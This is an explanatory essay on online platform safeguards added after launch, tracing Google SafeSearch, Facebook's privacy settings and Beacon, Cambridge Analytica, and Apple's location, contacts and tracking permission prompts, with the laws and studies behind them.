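# Platform safeguards added after launch, and what they predict for AI

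## What counts as a safeguard added after launch

A platform safeguard is a feature, rule or check that a company builds into an online product to prevent or reduce harm to its users or others. Examples include search filters, private accounts, age checks, blocking buttons and the removal of abusive posts. Some safeguards were in place when their product launched, but many were added years later, when the product already had millions of users and the company faced a scandal, a lawsuit or a new law. Everyone who used the product before then did so without that protection. Chatbots and other AI systems now raise the same question of whether safeguards will arrive at launch or years later, and the web's history is the obvious place to look for an answer.

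### Launch, lag and trigger

Launch means the day a product reaches the general public, so a trial with invited testers comes before it. Large platforms keep adding features, and each feature has its own launch date. Suppose a site opens with only public posts and adds private messaging five years later. A filter for abusive messages that arrives on the same day as the messaging is a pre-release safeguard. If the filter arrives two years after the messaging, it is a late safeguard with a lag of two years. Measuring from the site's opening would give a lag of seven years, including five when there were no private messages to filter.

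A trigger is the event or pressure that directly precedes a late safeguard. Steve Wood's *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024) gives a small example. Snapchat's Solar System feature showed paying subscribers how close they were to each friend by their position in that friend's "solar system". Snap switched it off by default in April 2024, amid concern that it was adding to children's anxiety. The public concern is the trigger, and the lag is the time between the feature's launch and the change. A trigger comes before the safeguard but doesn't always cause it, since the company may already have been working on the change.

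Some protections exist at launch, and others are added later. In mixed cases, a protection is available early on as a user tool, which works only if a user or parent finds it and turns it on, and later becomes a default, which applies unless someone turns it off. For example, a social network might let any member make an account private from the first day, then make every new teenage account private eight years later. Teenagers who didn't know about the setting would have waited eight years for a protection that others could have had from the start. Because a single lag can't describe both groups, it makes sense to record both dates and count the default as added after launch.

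A safeguard can also be late if the product launched with only a weak version of it. Asking users to enter their birthday is a form of age assurance, the general name for methods of establishing a user's age, but a child can defeat it by typing a different year. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), a university release about a study of 70 platforms, reported that 11 of them still relied on such self-declaration alone. If one of those platforms later adds a check that works, the effective safeguard is late, even though the platform had an age check at launch. A late safeguard is therefore one that a company adds, or makes effective, only after the product is in wide public use. Deciding whether a safeguard is effective takes judgement, and people will disagree about particular cases.

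### Four types of measure

Safeguards also differ in how much the person they protect has to do. Wood sorted the changes he found into four types and used the same four in his follow-up study, the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives*.

| Type | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| By default | Autoplay is off from the start | Nobody |
| Tools | Parental controls | A parent or child, who must find the control and turn it on |
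| Information | A reminder about screen time | The person who reads it |
| Support | A way to report harmful content or another user | Someone who has already met the harm |

The "by default" type corresponds to default protections, and "tools" to user tools. The boundaries are not always obvious. Wood puts age assurance under "by default" because it is a permanent part of the design, although users may have to show their face or a document to get past it. A default for teenagers also depends on the company knowing which users are teenagers.

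TSPA, the professional association for trust and safety staff, who handle abuse on online services, sorts measures by when they act, into those that prevent harm, those that reduce it and those that remedy it afterwards. Measures that share a category in one of the two schemes can fall into different categories in the other. Software that recognises a known abuse image before anyone sees it prevents harm, while a moderator who removes a reported post remedies it, but neither requires the viewer to change a setting.

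Wood counted as a "change" any alteration to a service's design, operation or governance that aimed to improve children's privacy and safety, so a measure's presence in his data is no evidence that it works. He was deputy head of the UK data protection regulator while it developed the children's design code whose effects he later studied. The research centre that published both studies gets its funding from the 5Rights Foundation, whose chair had proposed the code in Parliament. These ties are a reason for some care with his claims about what the code achieved, but they don't affect the four-way classification.

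### Five laws in the background

Section 230 of the US Communications Act, enacted in 1996, is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else provided, or holding the service liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. This protection does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property law or, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims. Since a 1998 amendment, services have had to tell new customers that parental controls are commercially available. The statute therefore leaves companies free to add safeguards, and protects them from damages for many harms caused by users' posts if they don't.

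Courts have not settled how far that protection covers a product's design. Claims that a service has a flawed design have had mixed results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in San Francisco, took up an appeal by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its ruling, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), holds that Section 230 is a defence against liability and gives no immunity from being sued, so Meta could not appeal before trial. The judges did not decide whether the section covers design choices, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). Sixteen days later, OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reported a proposed deal that would end the states' child-safety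 case against the company.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) governs the collection of children's data in the United States. Congress passed it in 1998, and the rule that implements it took effect in April 2000, according to the Federal Trade Commission's latest amendments to the rule, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). The law covers services directed to children under 13 and any other service that actually knows it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. These services must notify parents and get verifiable consent before collecting the information, and parents may later review and delete it. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amended rule.

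The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, issued the Age Appropriate Design Code, which took full effect in 2021. The code's 15 standards apply to any service that under-18s are likely to use, even if it isn't aimed at them. Settings must give high privacy by default, with location tracking and profiling off, unless the company can show a compelling reason to do otherwise. The code covers harm from the use of children's data, so it applies to a violent video only if the service used a child's data to select it.

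The UK's Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, covers content and design more broadly. Services must assess the risks they pose to children, remove illegal material, and keep children away from content such as depictions of self-harm, using age verification or age estimation where necessary. The child protection duties began in July 2025, according to the *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) by Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act. Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, describes government plans, announced in June 2026, to stop selected social media platforms from serving under-16s from spring 2027. The government has also confirmed default protections for 16- and 17-year-olds, aimed at infinite scroll and overnight use of social media.

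The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to all online platforms since February 2024. Platforms that children can use must take proportionate measures to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and may not show adverts based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are children. Platforms that the European Commission designates as very large must also assess their risks at least once a year, act to reduce them and undergo independent audits.

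COPPA was in force before Facebook, YouTube, Snapchat or TikTok existed, so each of them could have complied on its first day. The UK and EU laws took effect after these services had launched, so any safeguard those laws made them add had to come after launch. A product released now has to meet all of these rules from the start, but none of the five laws requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a product. LSE reported that Wood's second study recommends a step in that direction, with mandatory child-safety testing before launch for high-risk services.

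### Why famous cases exaggerate lateness

Safeguards added after launch leave more public records than those present at launch. A late safeguard comes with a dated press release, a news story about the scandal that came before it, and perhaps a court filing. Companies have little reason to announce that a safeguard was there from the start, and reporters seldom cover harm that did not occur. A list drawn from memory or headlines will therefore include too many late safeguards and too few original ones. Statisticians call this a selection problem, meaning that the way cases get into the sample distorts the answer.

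The distortion can be large. Suppose there are 100 safeguards, 60 present at launch and 40 added later, and the news covers half of the late ones but only one in twenty of the others. The news then covers 20 late safeguards and 3 that were present at launch, so a reader would conclude that 87% of safeguards arrive late when the true share is 40%. The distortion comes from the ratio between the two rates of coverage, which is ten to one here and turns true odds of 2 to 3 that a safeguard was late into apparent odds of 20 to 3.

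Wood's research was systematic but could not avoid this difficulty. For his first study, he logged 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced between 2017 and 2024. A log of changes leaves out whatever a service already had at launch. He also asked 50 companies what they had changed and why, but only eight answered, with limited information. For some services, he could not establish when existing measures had begun. The follow-up study covered 70 platforms and received five replies.

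Counts of announcements also miss some late safeguards. Wood heard of changes, some of them major, that companies never announced publicly. He warns against treating the totals as a score. Meta announced 61 changes and Snap 11, but these figures depend partly on where each platform started, and a service that launched with strong protections would have had less to announce. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, objects that such research takes the platforms at their word until independent testers can access their data. This is a fair criticism of using the counts as evidence of safety, but they are better evidence that particular changes took place on particular dates.

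The lag between a product's launch and a safeguard can be measured only once the safeguard arrives. A product that has gone ten years without some protection and still lacks it is therefore left out of the average, which makes the typical wait look shorter than it is. So a collection of famous cases can overstate how often safeguards come late while understating how long people wait for them.

A comparison is fair only if researchers choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. One way is to list products and harms, then record for each pairing whether a safeguard existed at launch, was added later or is still missing. Each entry needs the launch date of the product or feature and, if the safeguard exists, the date it was introduced. Safeguards added later also need a dated trigger and some evidence that connects the two.

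A trigger is hard to date when it is a law, because a law can take years to pass and come into force. The UK government published a first policy paper on internet safety in 2017 and a fuller one in 2019. The Online Safety Bill went to Parliament in 2021 and became law in 2023, and the duties to protect children began in 2025. Wood notes that companies often act before they have to, either to show that they can regulate themselves or to set the norms early. A change from 2022 might therefore be a response to the bill or unrelated to it. Wood found only five references to a specific piece of legislation in the company announcements he assessed, so he had to infer most of the links from timing and content, as with the cluster of changes in 2021, the year the design code took effect.

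Companies could settle much of this from their own records. TSPA suggests that a platform track what percentage of its safety features it built into a product at launch, a figure outsiders lack. Wood wants each company to publish a dated record of its child privacy and safety changes in one place. That record would show when companies added later safeguards, but it would omit those present at launch unless companies listed them too.

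## Search filters for sexual content

Google's SafeSearch, which removes sexually explicit pages and images from search results, began in 2000 as a user tool and became the default for users under 18 in 2021. The dates of most of the steps in between are known, so we can trace how this safeguard went from nonexistent to default.

### The first filters

Early search engines used programs called crawlers to visit web pages and index their words. Some pornographic sites exploited this by putting misleading text on their pages. Sullivan (1998) wrote in *The Search Engine Report July 1, 1998* that a search for "toys" or "spice girls" on any major engine would probably return adult sites near the top. A teacher had told Sullivan about running an innocent-looking search in front of a class and getting sites advertising pornography.

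Lycos launched in May 1994 and AltaVista in December 1995, according to the timeline in Search Engine Watch's *Search History Articles* (2004). Political pressure for filters came in July 1997, just after the Supreme Court ruled against the Communications Decency Act, which Congress had passed to keep indecent material away from children online. At a White House meeting that month, President Clinton asked for search engines that screened out objectionable material. On 6 October, 22 months after AltaVista's launch, AltaVista and a ratings company, Net Shepherd, launched Family Search, a separate site that checked AltaVista's results against a database of rated sites.

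The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) tested Family Search that November with 100 searches for schools, charities, museums and topics a child might study. The filter typically removed 95 to 99% of AltaVista's results. "Arbor Heights Elementary" went from 824 results to 3, and "Thomas Edison" from 11,522 to 9. The losses grew with the popularity of the topic, which suggests that Family Search examined only part of AltaVista's list or passed only a small set of approved pages. A panel is unlikely to have judged thousands of pages about Edison objectionable.

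Lycos announced SafetyNet on 29 June 1998, four years after Lycos itself launched. Sullivan called it the first filter on a major crawler-based engine. It detected words and phrasing common in adult material and moved those pages to the end of the results. It also ignored some words in the query, so a search for "sex education" became one for "education", and a search for "blue tits", a kind of bird, became one for "blue". Parents had to turn it on and set a password, but a child could turn it off by deleting the cookie that stored the setting. Lycos cited a survey it had commissioned, in which 67% of respondents wanted to be able to block adult sites while their children used the computer. InternetNews' *Lycos Offers Surfing Families a SafetyNet* also linked the launch to growing fears among parents. Lycos had publicly backed the White House's plans the year before, so demand from parents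 may not have been its only motive.

AltaVista later added a password-protected Family Filter to its main site, according to its head in the CBS News article *Improved AltaVista*. By 2005, the filter's default setting covered images, video and audio but not web pages, according to AltaVista's help page *Family Filter*.

### How SafeSearch scored a page

Google dropped the "beta" label from its search engine in September 1999. SurfWatch (2000), a maker of filtering software, announced on 9 May 2000 that Google had licensed its services for a forthcoming filter. By November the filter, SafeSearch, was an option on Google's preferences page, according to ONLINE's *Internet Search Engine Update* (2000). This was two years after the company's founding and no more than 14 months after the end of the beta. Neither a scandal nor a law directly preceded the filter. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin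 said in the announcement that many users preferred not to see pornography in their results. Competition probably mattered too, since AltaVista, Yahoo and Disney were already SurfWatch customers.

Matt Cutts, the engineer who wrote the first version of SafeSearch, later explained how it worked in a video that Seolium's *What is SafeSearch and how does it work?* transcribes. The software gave certain words a weight, added up the weights of those it found on a page, and classed the page as pornographic if the total was high enough for the page's length. Slang terms weighed more than medical ones. The misspelling "amature" was a strong sign, because it turned up far more often on pornographic pages than on pages about amateur radio.

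In an example with invented numbers, a filter gives "amature" a weight of 8 and "sex" a weight of 2, and removes any page that scores more than 5 points per 100 words. A 200-word page with "amature" three times and "sex" four times has 32 points, or 16 per 100 words, so the filter removes it. An 80,000-word novel with the same seven words scores 0.04, so the filter keeps it. A 200-word leaflet on sex education that uses "sex" twelve times scores 12, and the filter wrongly removes it.

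Raising the threshold to 13 would allow the leaflet and still block the first page. But an explicit page made up mostly of pictures, with few words to count, might score only 8 and would now get through. Removing the leaflet is overblocking, and allowing the page of pictures is underblocking. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better way of scoring pages.

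Cutts needed people to look for pornography that the first version of the filter had missed, but his colleagues were too busy. His wife baked cookies for anyone who found some, according to HuffPost's retelling of a story from Steven Levy's book *In the Plex*.

A search filter of this kind changes the list of results but does not change the websites themselves. If SafeSearch removes the second result, the third moves up and the searcher sees no gap. Filters on home or library computers usually showed an error page when they blocked a site, so their users knew that something was missing. Google displayed a notice that SafeSearch was on, but did not show which results it had removed or how many.

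### Edelman's test

Because the omissions were invisible, someone had to run each search twice to find them. Benjamin Edelman, a researcher at Harvard Law School, did this in March 2003 for about 2,500 hand-picked search terms. His *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch* lists 15,796 distinct addresses that appeared in ordinary results but were missing with SafeSearch on. They included the Library of Congress's index of legislation, the Israeli Prime Minister's Office, Northeastern University and many primary and secondary schools. The table gives the share of searches in each group that lost at least one result.

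| Search terms | Omission in the top 10 | Omission in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| National American newspapers | 54.2% | 100.0% |
| Countries | 25.8% | 99.0% |
| Fortune 1000 companies | 23.7% | 92.6% |
| American presidents | 23.3% | 97.7% |
| Most selective American colleges | 20.0% | 96.0% |
| American states and state capitals | 16.0% | 98.0% |
| Congressional committees | 8.3% | 97.9% |

The right-hand column makes the filtering look more severe than it was, because it counts a search even if only one of its hundred results is missing. If omissions fell at random, losing 4 results in every 100 would affect 98% of searches. The search for Iowa fits this rate. Edelman lists five omissions from it, including the state's geological survey and a federal court. The top-10 column is a better guide to ordinary use, since few people read a hundred results.

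Classifier mistakes explain only some of the 15,796 addresses. Other pages were sexually explicit. For about 27%, Google had no stored copy of the page, often because the site's owner had told crawlers not to visit, and SafeSearch omitted any page it could not examine. This rule was cautious, but Google had not documented it, and site owners had no reason to suspect a problem while their sites still appeared in ordinary searches.

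Edelman could find no principle behind SafeSearch's choices on sensitive subjects. It removed six of the top ten results for "sexuality", including a peer-reviewed journal, but kept the site of a scholarly society in the same field. It also let some explicit pages through when users were plainly searching for them. Edelman concluded that Google had put more effort into avoiding underblocking than overblocking. People who turned the filter on probably wanted this, but they had no easy way of knowing how much other material it would hide.

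Google showed the same priority in its instructions, which covered how to report an explicit page that SafeSearch had missed but not how to get a harmless page restored. Google had added a way to do this by 10 April 2003, according to an update to Edelman's study. The appeal process was itself a late safeguard, with a lag of more than two years, and the study probably prompted it. Appeals could still be slow much later. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google SafeSearch Filter Removed After A Month & New SafeSearch Notice* (2021) describes a hosting company that waited about a month for Google to lift the filter from its site.

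### Measured error rates

Edelman chose his searches by hand, so they could show that overblocking was common but not provide an error rate for the whole web. A study for the US Justice Department came closer to providing one, although it tested filters for homes and internet providers, not SafeSearch. The department was defending the Child Online Protection Act of 1998 (COPA, a different law from COPPA), which required commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages. It had to show that less restrictive measures would not be enough, and filters were the obvious alternative.

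Stark, the statistician who designed the tests, describes them in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*. A team classified pages drawn at random from Google's index in 2006 and MSN's in 2005, then tested 15 filter settings on samples of them. These are seven of the results for pages from Google's index.

| Filter setting | Adult pages allowed (underblocking) | Clean pages blocked (overblocking) |
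|---|---|---|
| AOL Mature Teen | 8.9% | 22.6% |
| CyberSitter Default | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| McAfee Young Teen | 16.1% | 12.4% |
| SafeEyes | 16.2% | 3.3% |
| MSN Pornography | 16.8% | 19.6% |
| Net Nanny Level 2 | 44.0% | 3.3% |
| Norton Default | 60.2% | 1.4% |

The strictest setting, AOL's, and the most lenient, Norton's, show the expected trade-off between missing adult pages and blocking clean ones. But SafeEyes missed about as many adult pages as McAfee's filter while blocking roughly a quarter as many clean ones, and it made fewer errors of both kinds than MSN's. A parent choosing between products could therefore reduce overblocking with little or no loss of protection.

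Even a low rate of overblocking removes a lot of harmless material, because adult pages made up only 1.1% of the index. Of 10,000 pages, about 110 would be adult. AOL's setting would block 100 of those and some 2,235 clean pages, or 22 clean pages for each adult one. For SafeEyes the ratio is about 3.5 to 1. But people do not search at random. Adult sites made up 14.1% of results for the most popular queries, and AOL's setting blocked only about 1.1 clean results there for each adult one.

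The Justice Department stood to gain from evidence that filters worked badly, so there is reason to examine the study's methods closely. But the study's random samples were a better basis for error rates than the other side's evidence, which came mostly from pages testers picked for convenience.

### From user tool to default

Few people seem to have used SafeSearch for text searches in its early years. On a webmasters' forum, mfagan (2002), in *Google Groups Adds SafeSearch*, recalled reading that under 1% of searches used it. Another member, who could see the setting in some visitors' referring URLs, found between 0.2% and 1.1%, depending on the site. This evidence is thin, but no better figure has been found. By 2003, Google's default was a "moderate" setting, meant to filter explicit images but not text. When Edelman tried it on ordinary web searches, it made no apparent difference.

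Microsoft fixed a problem with its own filter much faster. It launched its search engine Bing in June 2009, and the amount of pornography in the results immediately drew bad publicity. Microsoft responded by adding more filtering by 6 July, about a month after launch at most, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Makes It Faster To Find Pornography* (2009). Microsoft was correcting a new product while people were still deciding whether to use it, and rival engines had offered filters for years.

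In November 2009 Google let parents lock SafeSearch with their account password. Children had been able to change the setting easily, according to *Google adds lock to SafeSearch*, a SafeKids article. This known weakness was reason enough for the change, and there is no sign that a particular incident prompted it. Lycos had offered a password eleven years earlier. Large coloured balls on Google's results page let a parent or teacher see from across the room that the lock was on. *Google introduces SafeSearch locking ... but* (2009), a post on the PRIVACY Forum mailing list, welcomed the effort but doubted that it would stop technically skilled children. In February 2011 the lock failed for several days, leaving SafeSearch off in image searches for users who had set it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Safe Search Feature Gets Unlocked* (2011).

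In 2012 Google replaced the three settings for image search (off, moderate and strict) with a single checkbox. Even with the box unticked, explicit images now appeared only if the query clearly asked for them, unlike under the old "off" setting. Search Engine Land's *Google Updates SafeSearch Filter In Image Search* quotes Google's explanation that image search now worked the same way as web search. Some users objected, but the change protected people of any age from explicit images they hadn't asked for, whether or not they knew SafeSearch existed. No outside trigger for the change is apparent.

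The default for teenagers came in a larger package on 10 August 2021. Brooks (2021), in *Giving kids and teens a safer experience online*, announced that Google would turn SafeSearch on for existing users under 18 and for teenagers who opened new accounts. It was already on for children under 13 whose parents supervised their accounts. Google also said it would

- make the most private upload setting the default for 13- to 17-year-olds on YouTube, which it owns;
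- turn off YouTube's autoplay for under-18s and turn on reminders to take a break and go to bed;
- keep Location History off for under-18s, with no option to turn it on;
- stop targeting adverts at under-18s by age, gender or interests;
- let under-18s or their parents ask for the removal of their pictures from image results.

Brooks wrote that Google was complying with regulations that some countries were introducing, so the UK's design code is a possible cause. SafeSearch became the default for teenagers 21 years after it was introduced as a user tool, and Google had the basic technology throughout. The filter's accuracy may have been an obstacle in the early years, since a default that hid school websites and the Library of Congress would have been hard to defend to teachers. According to Cutts, better engineers later replaced the original code, so this obstacle must have weakened well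 before 2021.

The new default did not protect a 15-year-old who searched without signing in or whose account listed an adult's birthday. Google announced a further change in 2023 that covers some of these users. Neowin's *Google will soon blur explicit images from search results* describes a setting that blurs explicit images by default for anyone who has SafeSearch off, although signed-in users can change it.

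## Privacy settings and permission prompts

A privacy setting lets users choose who can see their information. A permission prompt makes an app ask the user before it can get data such as the phone's location. Both can protect users, but a company can also respond to a complaint by adding a setting without changing where the data goes. Facebook often did this. Horne's *Dark Patterns and Privacy Harms* counted more than 30 changes to Facebook's privacy controls in 15 years, based on the company's own announcements.

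### News Feed and Beacon

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and then spread to other universities. On 5 September 2006 it added News Feed, which listed friends' recent activity on each user's homepage, and Mini-Feed, which listed each user's own recent activity on their profile. Users could not opt out or control who got their updates, according to *Timeline* (Hiar, 2011). Ben Parr, a student at Northwestern University, started a protest group that gained 284,000 members in less than two days.

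Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised on 8 September, and Facebook (2006) announced a page of new settings the same day. Users could now keep certain actions out of the feeds, such as adding a friend, commenting on a photo or removing a relationship status. The feeds stayed on by default. Facebook said, accurately, that they showed people only what they already had permission to see, but friends who once had to visit a profile to notice a break-up now got the news on their homepage. The new settings were user tools that addressed this complaint for anyone who found them, and they arrived three days after the feeds launched.

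On 26 September, Facebook opened to anyone over 13 with an email address. This time it had controls ready before the launch, probably in part because of the protest three weeks earlier. Users could limit who could search for them, message them or add them as a friend.

Facebook launched Beacon, an advertising system, on 6 November 2007 with 44 shopping sites. When a Facebook user bought something on one of them, Beacon announced the purchase in their friends' News Feeds. Sean Lane's wife learned through Beacon that he had bought her a diamond ring as a Christmas surprise. The campaign group MoveOn.org started a petition and a Facebook group, which gained about 50,000 members in under ten days. Hiar writes that a Facebook vice-president then told the *New York Times* that Beacon had become opt-in, which was untrue.

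On 5 December 2007, a month after the launch, Facebook let users turn Beacon off permanently. Lane and others sued in August 2008, and Facebook decided to close Beacon in September 2009. It later agreed to settle the case by paying $9.5 million into a fund for a privacy foundation. The closure ended this flow of purchase data for all users, including those who had not opted out.

### The reversal of December 2009

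Facebook redesigned its privacy settings on 9 December 2009. It said users had found the old choices confusing and the new ones would be "easy, intuitive and accessible", according to CBS News' *How Facebook keeps making the same promises on data privacy* (2018). The redesign also made sharing with everyone the default and removed the News Feed controls of 2006, which had lasted three years and three months. Names, profile pictures, gender and friend lists became public, including friend lists that users had hidden. The FTC later charged that Facebook had neither warned these users nor asked for their approval. EPIC and several consumer groups complained to the FTC eight days after the redesign, according to EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*.

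*Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) tracked the profiles of 5,076 people who belonged to Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network in 2005, most of them undergraduates. The researchers took seven snapshots between November 2005 and May 2011, using an account that was in the network but had no friends, so "public" here means visible to any stranger at the university. The table gives the share of the group whose profile publicly showed each item.

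| Item | Nov 2005 | Oct 2009 | Nov 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hometown | 78.5% | 13.6% | 33.3% | 40.8% |
| High school | 86.0% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Favourite music | 66.9% | 13.5% | 36.8% | 36.2% |
| Favourite films | 65.6% | 13.1% | 25.7% | 26.4% |
| Birth date | 86.2% | 22.4% | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| Political views | 60.4% | 13.6% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Instant messenger name | 73.9% | 14.4% | 13.5% | 1.9% |

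Public disclosure of all twelve items the researchers tracked fell until October 2009. Ten of the twelve fell by 59 to 66% between March 2008 and October 2009. The similar drops suggest that many people closed their whole profile to strangers instead of deleting single entries. So people did use the privacy settings, at least in this group, although it took them several years.

Then some items rose again while others kept falling. Stutzman and colleagues trace the rise to two changes by Facebook. In December 2009, Facebook introduced a redesign with a step-by-step guide that did not make clear it would override some existing choices. In April 2010, it began turning profile entries such as hometown, education and favourite music into links to public pages. The window announcing this offered "Link All", "Ask Me Later" and, in smaller type, a way to choose pages one by one, but no button for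 refusing.

The pattern in the table supports this explanation. Disclosure rose for hometowns, schools and favourites, which were among the entries that Facebook converted, but kept falling for birth dates, which were not converted. If people had simply become more relaxed about privacy, disclosure of birth dates should have risen too. Home addresses fit less well, since their disclosure also rose slightly in 2010, although Facebook's announcement mentioned only the user's current city. Both changes happened between the same two snapshots, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. Early members at one university may also have behaved differently from Facebook's later users.

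The study's title refers to Facebook itself, apps and advertisers. People showed less to strangers but shared more with friends, on profiles that by 2012 had more than three times as many fields as in 2005. Facebook received everything they shared, apps could get much of it, and advertisers could use it to choose their audience. A setting that chooses which members see an entry doesn't limit any of this. That requires a separate control, such as the one ChatGPT's users later got over the use of their chats for training.

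### The 2011 order and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook agreed in November 2011 to settle eight charges by the FTC, and the order became final in August 2012. One charge concerned the changes of December 2009. Another concerned apps made by other companies: a user who chose to share something with "Friends Only" was also sharing it with the apps those friends used. Under the order, Facebook had to

- get users' express consent before making changes that override their privacy preferences;
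- stop misrepresenting how private their information was;
- block access to a user's material within 30 days of the user deleting the account;
- run a privacy programme and have independent auditors check it every two years for 20 years.

Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The terms dealt mainly with what Facebook told users and when it needed their consent. They did not ban apps from collecting data about a user's friends.

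According to Horne, Facebook changed the default audience for posts from the public back to friends, for teenagers in 2013 and more generally in 2014. But Shore and Steinman, in *Did You Really Agree to That?*, compared versions of Facebook's written privacy policy from 2005 to 2015 and found that its score had declined on 22 of 33 measures of privacy protection and transparency.

In March 2018 the public learned how much data apps could collect about their users' friends. About 270,000 people had installed "thisisyourdigitallife", an app by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan. It collected data about them and about any friends whose settings allowed it, as the default settings did. Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, obtained records on 87 million users, according to EPIC. That is about 320 people for each person who had installed the app and so arguably consented.

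EPIC's president had described this route to Congress in June 2008, and the FTC had included it in its 2011 charges. In April 2014, Facebook announced that apps would lose access to most data about users' friends, and gave existing apps a year to comply. By 2018, apps had therefore mostly stopped receiving this data, but Facebook had no way to retrieve the records they had already collected.

Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica on 16 March 2018, the day before newspapers reported the story. Later that month it redesigned its settings again, saying they had been too hard to find. CBS News listed the announcement with six similar ones dating back to September 2006. The redesign made existing controls easier to reach but did not change what Facebook collected.

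In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. According to Horne, the FTC alleged that Facebook could share users' information with their friends' apps even if they chose the most restrictive sharing settings, unless they also opted out on a separate page. EPIC says the settlement required no meaningful change in Facebook's practices. EPIC was not neutral, since it had brought the original complaint and tried to intervene in the case. But it also notes in its chronology that the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violations between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints.

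### Location and contacts on the iPhone

A phone's operating system can withhold data from an app until the user gives permission, so the system's maker doesn't have to rely on the app to behave well. Apple did this with location services, which it began offering in January 2008, according to *Consumer Privacy and Protection in the Mobile Marketplace* (Novelli, 2011), its testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The first time an app asked for the phone's location, the user had to choose "Don't Allow" or "OK". No app could bypass this prompt, including Apple's own, and an app that was refused received no location data. iOS 4 added a location switch for each app and an arrow icon that appeared when an app was using the phone's location.

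Until an update in May 2011, an iPhone could send Apple the identifiers of nearby Wi-Fi hotspots and phone masts, without the user's name, and store the locations it got back, even when location services were turned off. Apps received none of this data, so the permission prompt worked, but turning location services off did not stop everything a user would have expected.

iOS asked users for permission to access their location, but not their contacts. Tsai (2012), in *Path Uploads Your Entire iPhone Address Book to Its Servers*, repeats his 2010 complaint that he could not understand why iOS put so much emphasis on location permission when any app could read the address book and photos and upload them anywhere. Apple may have seen location as the more obvious danger.

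In February 2012 the developer Arun Thampi noticed that the app for Path, a social network, was sending his entire address book to the company's servers, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. He could not remember agreeing to this, and he got the same result with a fresh copy of the app. Path's chief executive, Dave Morin, replied that the company used the data to help people find their friends, according to The Next Web's *Path 2 uploads your address book*. Path's Android app had recently begun to ask permission first, and an iPhone version that also asked was waiting for Apple's approval.

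Apple's App Store guidelines already said that apps could not transmit data about a user without prior permission, as AppleInsider's *Path app under fire for unauthorized address book upload* pointed out. But Path had been in the store for over a year, and Apple's reviewers had apparently not noticed the violation. Other apps, including those of Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Yelp, also uploaded phone numbers or email addresses from users' contacts, some without asking first. About a week after Thampi's discovery, Apple promised that apps would need explicit approval to read contacts, as they already did for location. Apple added the prompt in iOS 6 in September 2012, about four years after the App Store opened.

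The contacts prompt changed the data flow, because an app could no longer read the address book if the user refused. Tsai noted that letting an app read the address book is different from letting it send the contents away, and a user who agrees to the prompt might want to allow only the first. Only the phone's owner gets the prompt, so the people listed in the address book have no say, just as the friends of Kogan's users had none.

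### App Tracking Transparency

Apple extended the permission prompt to advertising on 26 April 2021. Every Apple device has a random advertising identifier. If a game and a shopping app from different companies can both read it, advertisers can link the two apps' data to the same device and combine it. Until 2021, apps could read the identifier unless the user had opted out in the device's settings. The new policy, App Tracking Transparency, requires apps to show a prompt asking for permission before they track the user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, or if the app never asks, Apple withholds the identifier. Users can also block all apps from asking, and apps may not ask anyone under 18.

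The change does not prevent every kind of tracking. A company can still follow a user across its own apps through a second identifier. Apple forbids fingerprinting (recognising a device by its combination of technical features), but many apps can still collect the information needed to do it.

Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) measured the effect in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, using data from a company that buys advertising space on phones. In the United States, the identifier was available for an average of 73% of adverts on Apple devices before the change and 18% after it. The share on Android phones stayed at about 94%, so a general trend in advertising can't explain the fall.

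Their figures for 31 March 2022 show where the losses came from. Adults accounted for 93% of the adverts, and 54% of those went to people who had not blocked all tracking requests. Apps had asked these people for permission in 93% of cases, and users had agreed in 36% of the cases where they were asked. Advertisers could therefore track about 17% of the adverts (0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36).

These are shares of adverts, so people who use their phones a lot count for more. One of the researchers, Koschella, also runs an advertising technology company. Consent rates published by firms that sell services to app developers vary widely. IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT* and *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* report figures from Flurry and Adjust, and IT Brief UK reports AppsFlyer's.

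| Who measured | Period | Share consenting |
|---|---|---|
| Flurry | Soon after launch in 2021 | 4% in the US, 12% worldwide |
| Adjust | May 2021 | 16% |
| Adjust | 2022 | 25% |
| Kraft and colleagues | March 2022 | 36% of those asked in the US, 17% of all adverts |
| AppsFlyer | 2025 | 47% in Germany, just under 51% in France |

The table does not show that consent rose from 4% to 51%, because the firms looked at different countries and apps, and the rate depends heavily on whether it includes people whom no app ever asked. That choice alone makes the two figures from Kraft and colleagues differ by a factor of two. Adjust's two figures are better evidence that consent rose, at least in the first year.

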